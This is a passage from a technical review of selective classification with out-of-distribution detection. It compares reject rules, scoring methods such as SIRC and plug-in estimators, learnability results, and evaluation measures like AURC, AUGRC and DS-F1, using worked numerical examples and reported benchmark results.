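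The rule needs both the chance of error and a measure of unfamiliarity, because these are separate quantities. A score based only on ID error gives A and B the same value, so it cannot accept one and reject the other. If the score used only the density ratio, C would be the last of the three to be rejected, even though the classifier is wrong on a quarter of familiar inputs like it.

The rule rejects B even though B has only a 25% chance of being OOD, because answering would give an average loss of 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.29, compared with 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for rejecting. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, the left side for B would fall to 0.08 and the system should answer. With no OOD inputs, π = 0 and the rule becomes Chow's rule, r(x) ≤ c.

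Rejecting an OOD input may also incur a loss, for instance if a person has to look at every rejected picture. If every rejection incurs a loss of c, d − c replaces d in the rule. If d is also 1, the rule simplifies to answering when the total probability of a wrong answer is at most c, where every answer on an OOD input counts as wrong. This is Chow's rule applied to the whole mixture. Calculating that probability still requires both r(x) and λ(x).

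### A sloping boundary and two thresholds

On a plot of r(x) against λ(x), the rule accepts the inputs below a sloping line. With the costs above, the line runs from r = 0.2 at λ = 0 to r = 0 at λ = 1.8. The more familiar an input is, the less reliable the classifier can be on inputs like it before the rule rejects it.

Two separate thresholds do not allow this trade-off. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, for example, Li and colleagues accept an input only if its OOD score passes one threshold and its confidence score passes another, so the accepted inputs lie in a rectangle on a plot of the two scores.

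| Input | r(x) | λ(x) | Left side of the rule | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.161 | Answer |
| E | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.187 | Answer |
| F | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.317 | Reject |

Any pair of thresholds that accepts D and E must allow r up to 0.15 and λ up to 1.5, so it also accepts F. However, separate thresholds have the practical advantage that each quantity only has to rank the inputs correctly. The sloping line requires correct numerical values because it adds the two quantities together.

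### Three formulations with the same kind of solution

Costs like c and d can be hard to set. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, therefore compare three ways to state the goal:

- Minimise the average cost, given a price for each outcome.
- Minimise the error rate on accepted ID inputs, while accepting at least a given share of ID inputs and at most a given share of OOD inputs.
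- Minimise the same error rate, while accepting at least a given share of ID inputs and ensuring that at least a given share of everything accepted is ID.

They prove that the best solution has the same form for all three. The classifier picks the class with the lowest expected loss on ID data, and the system answers if r(x) + μλ(x) is below a threshold. If the two are equal, the system sometimes chooses at random whether to answer. The costs or limits affect only the weight μ and the threshold. The classifier does not need to change because an answer on an OOD input is equally bad whichever class it names.

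The second formulation, unlike the third, does not require knowing π, which is useful because the share of unfamiliar inputs is often unknown and may change.

Franc and colleagues illustrate the result with artificial data on a line. Three familiar classes have bell-shaped distributions centred at −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs cluster tightly around 3, the centre of one of those classes. The selector must accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs.

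| Score | Error rate on accepted ID inputs |
|---|---|
| r(x) alone | Cannot meet the limits |
| λ(x) alone | 15.7% |
| r(x) + 0.2 λ(x) | 14.3% |
| r(x) + μλ(x), with the best μ | 13.3% |

They knew both distributions exactly in this example. On real images, they replaced r and λ with existing scores, and the gains were much smaller. For a CIFAR-10 classifier accepting 80% of familiar images, the error rate was 0.676% with MSP, 0.665% with KNN and 0.652% with a combination of the two. The combination made about two fewer mistakes than MSP per 8,000 answers. They also set the limit on accepted OOD images to the highest share that any of the compared methods accepted, so the test did not require strong OOD detection.

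In one experiment by Franc and colleagues, a single detector called ReAct separated familiar data from OOD data better than their combinations did, which contradicts their conclusion that the combinations consistently outperform other methods on every measure. The familiar data were handwritten digits and the OOD data were pictures of clothing. ReAct had an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.962 and 0.976 for the combinations.

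### SIRC

The density ratio is the weak point of the rule because p(x | OOD) is usually unknown. One option is to substitute a score that tends to be unusual for unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed a method of this kind before the optimal rule for the problem had been worked out. Their Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) relies on MSP for most inputs and gives weight to a second score S only when S is unusually low. With MSP as the main score, SIRC ranks inputs by

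(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−(S − a)/σ))

where higher values mean less trust. Here σ is the standard deviation of S on familiar data, and a is three standard deviations below its average.

For a familiar input with an average S, the second factor is 1.05, so the result depends almost entirely on MSP. For an input whose S is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4. An MSP of 0.95 then gives a value of 0.42, the same as an MSP of 0.6 with an average S.

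Xia and Bouganis tried two choices for S. One is the L1 norm of the feature vector, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The other, the residual score, is based on how far the features lie outside the directions in which familiar features mainly vary. They trained ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and set each threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified familiar images. The table shows how many misclassified and OOD images also passed, with the OOD figures averaged over nine data sets.

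| Score | Misclassified ID images accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| SIRC with MSP and residual | 52% | 35% |

SIRC rejected as many OOD images as energy did without accepting more mistakes. Most of the benefit came from images very unlike the training data. MSP accepted 57% of random-noise images and SIRC accepted 11%, but both accepted 60% of images from ImageNet classes similar to the 200 familiar ones. SIRC also did little harm when the second score was useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual score alone was worse than chance, but SIRC accepted 27% of them, the same as MSP.

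SIRC ranks inputs by r + rG, where 1 − MSP estimates r and G is the exponential in the formula, whereas the optimal rule uses r + μλ. Even if G were proportional to the density ratio, SIRC would multiply it by r, so unfamiliarity would count for very little when the classifier is confident. An aeroplane with an MSP of 0.9999 would reach a value of 0.42 only if its S were more than 11 standard deviations below average. The optimal rule can reject an aeroplane even if r is zero.

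### Plug-in estimators with surrogate scores

A plug-in estimator takes the optimal rule and replaces its unknown quantities with estimates. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule of the same form as the one above and proposes two ways to estimate its terms. It also shows why MSP alone can fail. Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs also encounters foxes in use.

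| Picture | True probabilities of cat, dog, fox | Probabilities of cat, dog if we leave out foxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 | 0.9, 0.1 |

A perfectly trained cat-and-dog classifier outputs the values in the last column, because its training data contain no foxes. MSP therefore ranks the second picture as more trustworthy, although it almost certainly shows a fox.

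Narasimhan and colleagues' "black-box" estimator uses MSP and an existing OOD score, and needs only familiar data. It treats the OOD score as an estimate of p(x | ID)/p(x | OOD), and adds the score's reciprocal, λ(x), weighted by μ, to the estimated chance of error, r(x). They prove that the resulting loss is close to the optimal rule's if both estimates are accurate. But an OOD score can rank inputs well without estimating the ratio accurately. For example, squaring λ(x) leaves its ranking unchanged but changes the sum r(x) + μλ(x), and so can change which inputs the system accepts.

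Their experiments illustrate this risk. The table gives the average penalty on accepted inputs across rejection rates (lower is better). Half of the test images were OOD, and answering on one of them was penalized three times as heavily as a mistake on a familiar image.

| Method | CIFAR-100 and scenes | CIFAR-100 and textures | ImageNet and scenes | ImageNet and textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.337 | 0.350 | 0.227 | 0.220 |
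| SIRC, L1 norm | 0.330 | 0.325 | 0.222 | 0.226 |
| SIRC, residual | 0.333 | 0.355 | 0.211 | 0.219 |
| Plug-in, L1 norm | 0.286 | 0.241 | 0.261 | 0.270 |
| Plug-in, residual | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.191 | 0.252 |

The plug-in estimator with the L1 norm beat MSP and SIRC on all five OOD sets in the CIFAR-100 experiment, but it was worse than MSP on all eight OOD sets in the ImageNet experiment. With the residual score, it was the best method on five of the eight ImageNet sets and the worst on another. An engineer without examples of the unfamiliar inputs would not know which version to choose. SIRC gained less when its second score was good but usually lost less when that score was bad, and these smaller losses may matter more in practice than having the optimal form.

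### Learning the density ratio from deployment data

A deployed system collects unlabelled inputs, some of them unfamiliar. Narasimhan and colleagues' second estimator uses another classifier, trained to tell these "wild" inputs from ones known to be familiar, to estimate the density ratio without anyone labelling which inputs are OOD.

The second classifier estimates w(x) = p(x | wild)/p(x | ID). Since the wild inputs are a mixture,

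w(x) = (1 − π) + π · λ(x)

where π is now the share of OOD inputs in the wild sample. On an input that is certainly familiar, λ(x) = 0, so w(x) = 1 − π, which reveals π. Suppose w averages 0.9 on pictures that are certainly cats or dogs, so that π = 0.1. A new picture with w = 1.2 then has a density ratio of (1.2 − 0.9)/0.1 = 3, like input B.

The calculation requires some inputs that are certainly familiar. Narasimhan and colleagues use a random sample of ID images in their experiments, which is safe only if OOD inputs never fall where ID inputs do. If the two distributions overlap completely, the average of w over random ID inputs is 1 whatever π is, so the estimate of π is 0. Prototypical examples, which the paper also suggests, would be safer.

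When the wild sample contained the same kind of OOD images as the test set, this estimator performed best on five of seven OOD sets, even though only 10% of the wild images were OOD. In another experiment, the wild sample contained a different kind of OOD images, and the black-box estimator with the L1 norm, which used no wild data, did better on four of five sets.

In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) propose a similar method, POSCOD, that also accounts for familiar images in the wild sample. Suppose the wild and familiar samples are the same size and half of the wild images are OOD. An obviously familiar image is then twice as likely to come from the familiar sample as from the wild one, so the second classifier should give it a 2/3 probability of coming from the familiar sample, not nearly 1. POSCOD adds an upper limit of this kind to the classifier's formula and learns its value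 from the data.

POSCOD was tested on an ImageNet classifier. The measure below averages the error rate on accepted ID images and the share of OOD images accepted, over all levels of ID acceptance, so lower is better. SSB-hard contains OOD images that are hard to distinguish from ImageNet images.

| Method | SSB-hard | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.5% | 12.2% |
| Best SIRC with an existing OOD score | 17.0% | 9.5% |
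| Best linear combination with an existing OOD score | 17.4% | 7.0% |
| SIRC with the learned density ratio | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| Learned density ratio alone | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| Linear combination with the learned density ratio | 6.4% | 4.4% |

On SSB-hard, combining MSP with existing OOD scores hardly helped, but combining it linearly with the learned density ratio cut the measure by almost two thirds. The ratio did not do well alone because it carries little information about mistakes on familiar images.

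The comparison makes the linear form look more important than it is. In a related test, Franc and colleagues learned the density ratio from clean OOD images and tuned both combinations on the test set. SIRC's result on SSB-hard was then 6.6%, compared with 5.9% for the linear combination. SIRC's result had been 13.2% with its default settings, so those settings caused most of its disadvantage. On another OOD set, tuned SIRC was slightly better than the linear combination.

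The test also favoured POSCOD because half of its wild images were OOD and came from the same data set as the OOD test images. Its results show how much deployment data can help when future unfamiliar inputs resemble past ones. The results of Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that much of this benefit can disappear when the new inputs are different.

### Comparing right answers with wrong answers

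Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, avoid separating ID from OOD inputs. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses, to the hypotheses that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. The best score is then the likelihood ratio

p(x | right) / p(x | wrong)

or any increasing function of it. Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

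This ratio differs from λ(x) because "wrong" includes mistakes on familiar classes as well as answers on new ones. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying the ratio by the overall odds of a right answer gives the odds that the answer on x is right. Ranking inputs by the ratio therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the total probability of a right answer, which is what we need when every rejection has a loss of c and every wrong answer has a loss of 1.

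Heng and Soh present it as an advantage that their approach does not distinguish between types of shift. This simplifies the formula but leaves the unknown density in it, because p(x | wrong) includes the density of aeroplanes if they appear in use. They also prove that MSP is optimal if it equals the true probability of being right on each input. A two-class classifier cannot meet this condition on an aeroplane, since its MSP is at least 0.5 and its chance of being right is zero.

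Their practical methods estimate the ratio from training examples that the classifier got right or wrong. One of them, Δ-KNN, uses

log(distance to wrong examples / distance to right examples)

in feature space, averaged over the nearest neighbours of each kind. If an input is 2 units from the right examples and 4 from the wrong ones, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. Ordinary KNN does not separate the right examples from the wrong ones, so it takes no account of where the classifier tends to fail.

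They tested these scores on ImageNet mixed with covariate-shifted versions, such as sketches and corrupted photographs. They also tried RLog, an existing score equal to the difference between the two largest logits. The table gives average AURC for a CLIP model and EVA, a network trained with ImageNet labels. The averages cover different test sets for the two networks, so only numbers within a column are comparable.

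| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.084 | 0.054 |
| KNN | 0.098 | 0.056 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| RLog | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| Δ-KNN and RLog | 0.050 | 0.040 |

Taking account of past mistakes improved KNN considerably, but the resulting score, Δ-KNN, did slightly worse than the simple logit difference. Combining the two gave the best result for CLIP. For EVA, combining RLog with a version of the Mahalanobis score did slightly better still, at 0.039. The gains on product reviews were small. Under a covariate shift, the best combination had an AURC of 0.136, compared with 0.139 for MSP.

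Heng and Soh report that their methods also performed best on images from new classes, but the design of Δ-KNN does not guarantee this. If an aeroplane is 100 units from the right examples and 101 from the wrong ones, its score is about 0.01, nearly the same as for a familiar input equally close to both.

### When OOD detection can be learned

Better algorithms cannot fully replace information about unfamiliar inputs. Inputs A and B have the same chance of ID error and differ only in their density ratios. Suppose two hospitals receive identical familiar scans but different unfamiliar ones, so that the same kind of scan is like A in the first hospital and B in the second. The best decision is to answer in the first and reject in the second, but a method trained only on familiar scans learns the same rule in both.

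Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study this limit using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A problem is learnable in this sense if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as we like to the best achievable result for every permitted distribution. They show that OOD detection is not learnable from ID data alone if any combination of ID and OOD distributions is permitted. Franc and colleagues extend the result to the joint problem of rejecting mistakes and OOD inputs, except in the trivial case where the algorithm has no choice between selectors.

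*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, gives conditions for success and failure. Overlap between ID and OOD inputs is one obstacle, because no detector can both accept and reject the same input. Judging detectors by AUROC instead of average loss does not avoid the difficulty.

Even when familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap, OOD detection is not always learnable. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that it is learnable in this case if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, a network of fixed size cannot draw a tight enough boundary around every possible set of familiar inputs, and OOD inputs may lie between the boundary and the familiar ones. Digital images meet the condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by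 32 pixels, so learnability in this sense does not imply that a realistic training set is large enough.

OOD detection can be learnable when the possibilities are more limited. If only finitely many ID distributions can occur and the inputs lie in a bounded region, it is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution, there must be a detector that is nearly the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of OOD input that might accompany them. A detector for photographs of cats and dogs can satisfy this if the only unfamiliar pictures are aeroplanes and trucks, but not if they include foxes that look exactly like some of the dogs. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed when OOD images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, but that no single algorithm will work everywhere.

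These results also depend on how strictly learning is defined. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of examples must be enough for every permitted case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number can depend on the case. They show that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases. This weaker guarantee is less useful to an engineer, because the number of examples needed may depend on the inputs missing from the training data.

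## How does each field measure success, and when do the measures disagree?

UQ researchers compare predicted probabilities with true classes, OOD researchers check whether unfamiliar inputs get lower scores than familiar ones, and abstention researchers count the mistakes among the answers a system gives. The same score can therefore do well in one field and badly in another. The best rule for rejecting both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs needs two quantities, but most benchmarks test a score on only one kind of rejection.

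### Log loss, Brier score and calibration error

For N test inputs with true classes yᵢ, the log loss is

log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

It is 0 if the network always gives the true class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pₖ(xᵢ) − tᵢₖ)²

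Here tᵢₖ is 1 if k is the true class of input i and 0 otherwise. The score lies between 0 and 2, and lower is better for both measures.

In the first section's example, the network misclassified three of ten photographs of cats and dogs, with confidences of 0.93, 0.68 and 0.54. Its log loss on the ten photographs is 0.57 and its Brier score is 0.37. A network that always gave both classes equal probability would get 0.69 and 0.50. The mistake at 0.93 accounts for almost half of each total. If the network had been 99.9% confident in that mistake, its log loss on the picture would have risen from 2.66 to 6.91, but its Brier score only from 1.73 to 2.00. Because a single probability of zero for the correct class would make the log loss infinite, researchers often set a minimum probability, such as the 10⁻¹⁵ in *ShiftGuard* (2026).

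Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. The result depends on the bins, as Gillis and Trappenberg warn. With a single bin, the ten photographs have an accuracy of 70% and an average confidence of 81.7%, so the ECE is 0.12. With five equal bins between 0.5 and 1, it is 0.20. Ten pictures exaggerate the problem, but published ECE values are comparable only if the binning is the same.

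The log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means a network gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. They reward both calibration and sharpness, which is how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. All three measures require the true class, so they cannot be applied to the aeroplane, whose class is not on the network's list. They also require probabilities, so they cannot evaluate a score such as a distance in feature space.

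### AUROC and the false-positive rate

OOD researchers use the outlier label, which records whether an input is ID or OOD. With n ID inputs xᵢ and m OOD inputs x′ⱼ,

AUROC = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[κ(xᵢ) > κ(x′ⱼ)]

where the bracket is 1 if the ID input has the higher score and 0 if not (a tie counts as one half). The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) comes from a single threshold. We set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass.

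Neither measure depends on whether the classifier's answers are right. But *Average of Pruning* (2023) explains that researchers also use these two measures for detecting mistakes, with misclassified inputs in place of the OOD ones. An AUROC of 0.9 can therefore describe either OOD detection or mistake detection.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) advises against fitting a threshold to the OOD sets used in the final test, since nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs a model will receive. It recommends choosing the threshold on ID data or a separate OOD set and using it for every test set. FPR95 is consistent with this advice because its threshold depends only on ID data.

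### Selective risk and AURC

Abstention researchers often report selective risk at a fixed coverage, such as the error rate among the 80% of inputs with the highest confidence. AURC averages over all coverage levels:

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

where Rₖ is the share of mistakes among the k inputs with the highest scores. For the ten photographs it is 0.15. Both measures use the failure label, which records whether the classifier's answer is wrong. They ignore the numerical values of the scores and depend only on the ranking.

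| Measure | Label | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, Brier score | True class | OOD inputs |
| ECE | Right or wrong answer | OOD inputs; whether the score separates right from wrong answers |
| AUROC and FPR95 for OOD detection | ID or OOD | Whether answers are right |
| Selective risk, AURC | Right or wrong answer | Calibration; why an answer is wrong |

Measures from UQ and abstention can disagree even when every input is familiar. An example is the earlier two-class network that is right 80% of the time and either gives every answer a score of 0.8 or gives right answers 0.52 and wrong ones 0.51.

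| Score | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.52 if right, 0.51 if wrong | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The constant score is better on the first three measures and ten times worse on AURC. For tied scores, *ShiftGuard* averages the risk over random orderings, which gives the 0.20 here. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a milder conflict in ensembles. Averaging several networks makes the probabilities less extreme, which may worsen ECE, but it dampens the confident mistakes of individual networks, which may improve AURC.

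### Six inputs and two scores

A test with OOD inputs can reverse the order of two scores. Suppose there are three ID inputs that the classifier gets right (C), one that it gets wrong (W), and two OOD inputs (O). From most to least trusted, two scores rank them as follows:

- Score A: W C C C O O
- Score B: C C C O W O

Score A ranks all four ID inputs above both OOD inputs, so its AUROC for OOD detection is 1. Score B ranks one O above W, so it orders seven of the eight ID-OOD pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 0.875.

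Now suppose the system should refuse both W and O. As we accept the inputs one at a time, the error rate among those accepted is

- Score A: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5, 1/2
- Score B: 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/5, 1/2

The averages are the AURCs.

| Measure | Score A | Score B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ID against OOD | 1.00 | 0.875 | A |
| FPR95 | 0% | 50% | A |
| AURC, ID inputs only | 0.52 | 0.06 | B |
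| AURC, W and O as failures | 0.50 | 0.19 | B |

Score B does worse than Score A on the OOD test only because it ranks an unfamiliar input above a mistake, which makes no difference to a user who wants neither. Score A ranks the mistake above every other input, but the OOD test counts this as correct.

Jaeger and colleagues suggest removing misclassified in-distribution (ID) inputs when testing how well a score detects new classes. Without W, both scores have an AUROC of 1. This is fairer to score B, but finding the fault in score A still requires a separate test on ID inputs.

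The same reversal occurs in Franc and colleagues' artificial example, which has three familiar classes on a line. They compare AUROC with OSCR, which is based on how often the classifier is right on the ID inputs it accepts, for each rate at which it accepts OOD inputs.

| Score | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio λ alone | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| r + 0.2 λ | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Chance of error r alone | 0.76 | 0.86 |

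Ranking by OSCR exactly reverses the ranking by AUROC. In tests on real images, the existing score with the best AUROC never had the best OSCR.

### The weight of a confident mistake

Jaeger and three colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for any method meant to detect a classifier's failures, because it combines accuracy and ranking and works with any score. Three of the four later co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024), which argues that AURC gives far too much weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking.

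A formula in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) shows how much. For a large test set,

AURC = E[−ln(1 − G) · ℓ]

where G is the share of inputs with a lower score and ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A mistake in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one above 99% of the inputs has a weight of 4.6, and the weight has no upper limit. This happens because selective risk divides by the number of accepted inputs. When the system accepts only ten, a single mistake means an error rate of 10%.

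The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) can improve even when both the classifier and its ranking of predictions get worse. Traub and colleagues show this with rankings of 20 predictions, though ten predictions are enough to show it.

| Ranks of the mistakes | Accuracy | AUROC, right against wrong | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
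| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

The third ranking has lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than the first, but a better AURC.

The last column is Traub and colleagues' replacement, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalized risk is the number of accepted mistakes divided by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones. If the system accepts ten of 1,000 inputs and one answer is wrong, the selective risk is 10% but the generalized risk is 0.1%. Averaging generalized risk over all coverage levels gives each mistake a weight of G, so a mistake at the very top counts only twice as much as one in the middle. With AUROC measuring how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a for accuracy,

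AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Improving either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always lowers AUGRC. AUGRC is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher score. Traub and colleagues leave out the half in their description. In the six-input example, with W and O as failures, AUGRC is 0.21 for score A and 0.125 for score B, so B is still better, but by less.

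On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a system that had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. The worse AURC came from a few of that system's 446 mistakes, which it made with very high confidence on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC may therefore amplify errors in the test labels. When they ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six data sets.

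There is still a case for AURC. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considers AUGRC but keeps a measure based on AURC because AUGRC gives less weight to the error rate at low coverage, the study's focus. The two measures ranked the study's methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. If a system will answer only the tenth of inputs with the highest confidence scores, an error near the top of the confidence ranking is worse than one in the middle. In that case, a simpler option is to report selective risk at the coverage the system will use.

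The malware study uses excess AURC, which is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. It was meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but Traub and colleagues cite several studies showing that it still depends on accuracy.

In its usual form, AURC also treats all mistakes as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that swapping the ranks of a minor mistake and a serious one leaves AURC unchanged, and the same is true of any measure that depends only on which answers are wrong. To tell the two rankings apart, an evaluator has to replace the 0-or-1 loss with one that reflects how serious each mistake is.

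### Two scores with two thresholds

A single ranking has to do two jobs when a system must refuse both mistakes and OOD inputs. Li and colleagues propose two measures for the systems in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, where an input must pass both an OOD threshold and a confidence threshold. DS-F1, where DS means "double scoring", uses

- precision = right answers given / all answers given
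- recall = right answers given / all ID inputs

and takes the best balance between them over all pairs of thresholds:

DS-F1 = max 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose score A is the OOD score, and a confidence score ranks the same six inputs C O C C W O. With either score alone, the best F1 is 0.75, which we get by accepting its top four inputs. If we accept only the inputs in the top four of both scores, the three C's remain, so precision is 1, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86. Recall cannot reach 1 because W is an ID input that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier with accuracy a, perfect rejection gives a DS-F1 of 2a/(1 + a), so the measure depends on accuracy as well as the two scores.

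DS-AURC covers the whole range of thresholds. For each share u of ID inputs that the system accepts, it takes the pair of thresholds with the lowest risk, where

risk = (accepted ID mistakes + accepted OOD inputs) / all accepted inputs

DS-AURC = ∫₀¹ min risk(u) du

Li and colleagues prove that adding a second score cannot make either measure worse, because setting that score's threshold low enough to reject nothing leaves the original system unchanged. Both measures use thresholds chosen with the test labels, so the finding that two scores consistently beat one partly follows from how the measures are defined. The size of the gain is more informative, as is whether it persists when the thresholds are chosen on other data.

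One test used a CIFAR-100 network, with MSP as the confidence score and ReAct as the OOD score. The thresholds were chosen with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested with handwritten digits as the OOD data. Together, the two thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.9% for the better single score. The best pair of thresholds in hindsight would have given 31.9%. Using two scores still helped, but DS-F1 overstated what the system would have achieved in use.

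### Far OOD, near OOD and SURE+

Li and colleagues then combined MSP with many OOD scores on OpenOOD, a standard collection of OOD tests. When CIFAR-100 is the familiar data, the near OOD images come from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones include digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. When ImageNet is the familiar data, the near images come from classes that are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and the far ones include plants, animals and textures. The table gives DS-AURC, where lower is better.

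| Scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.202 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| MSP and GRAM | 0.201 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.097 |
| MSP and KNN | 0.197 | 0.335 | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

The best OOD score in the table cut DS-AURC on far OOD images by 15% for CIFAR-100 and 21% for ImageNet. On near OOD images, the largest reductions were 3% for CIFAR-100 and 6% for ImageNet. The gains look smaller in DS-F1. On far OOD images for ImageNet, the best score paired with MSP raised DS-F1 only from 79.1% to 79.6%.

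Testing scores one at a time can mislead. On CIFAR-100 with far OOD images, GRAM alone had an AURC of 0.549, much worse than MSP's 0.368, because it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. But of all the OOD scores, GRAM gave the best result on the same test when combined with MSP.

DS-F1 treats its two scores identically, since an input must pass both thresholds, so swapping them should not change the result. Yet Li and colleagues report that DS-F1 on near OOD images fell from 67.5% to 47.3% when MSP and ViM swapped roles, and they recommend MSP as the confidence score partly for that reason. This comparison cannot be right, and the fall presumably comes from a calculation error.

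The paper's main example compares two ways of training a CIFAR-100 network: ordinary training with cross-entropy loss, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate (77.8% compared with 77.3%) and detected handwritten digits better, but its AURC on familiar images was worse (0.069 compared with 0.062). Ordinary training scored better on both joint measures when Li and colleagues combined MSP with KLM, an OOD score that compares the network's probabilities with typical ones for each class.

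That conclusion depends on which OOD score is used. Averaged over all the far OOD sets, ordinary training had a higher DS-F1 than CutMix with KLM (57.1% to 55.9%), but CutMix had the higher DS-F1 with KNN (59.8% to 58.3%), and its DS-AURC was also better. A joint measure can rank two complete systems, but not two training methods that work best with different OOD scores.

The measures conflict more clearly for SURE, an earlier training recipe for detecting mistakes. It improved AURC on familiar CIFAR-100 images from 0.062 to 0.045 but worsened AUROC on far OOD images from 0.79 to 0.74. Li and colleagues changed the recipe to make SURE+, which also trains on blends of two images and on images mixed with textures, and averages the network's weights over the course of training.

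| Training on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | DS-F1, near | DS-F1, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 67.4% | 57.0% |
| SURE | 80.6% | 68.1% | 53.1% |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 70.7% | 61.4% |

These figures use MSP for both scores, so the gains come from training alone. Some of the gain comes from better accuracy, which raises the highest possible DS-F1 from 87.2% to 89.9%. Mixing in textures produced the last and largest improvement on far OOD images, and may have helped especially with the texture set. For a DINOv3 network on ImageNet, SURE+ was best in most comparisons. However, its lowest DS-AURC on near OOD images was 0.145, while another training method combined with the Mahalanobis score reached 0.140.

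### The share of OOD inputs in the test

Unlike AUROC and FPR95 for OOD detection, AURC, AUGRC, DS-F1 and DS-AURC depend on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set when those inputs count as failures. That proportion can determine which method scores best.

We can calculate the error rate among accepted inputs from the previous section's acceptance rates for Xia and Bouganis' ResNet-50, which misclassified 19% of familiar images. Energy accepted fewer OOD images than MSP but more misclassified familiar ones, and SIRC with the residual score matched the better of the two on each measure. If every answer on an OOD image counts as wrong, the error rates are as follows.

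| Share of OOD inputs | MSP | Energy | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 15% | 12% |
| 10% | 16% | 18% | 15% |
| 50% | 41% | 39% | 37% |

MSP is better than the energy score until OOD inputs make up about 30% of the total. Energy would therefore do better on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, but a hospital where 1% of the scans are unfamiliar would get more wrong answers with energy than with MSP.

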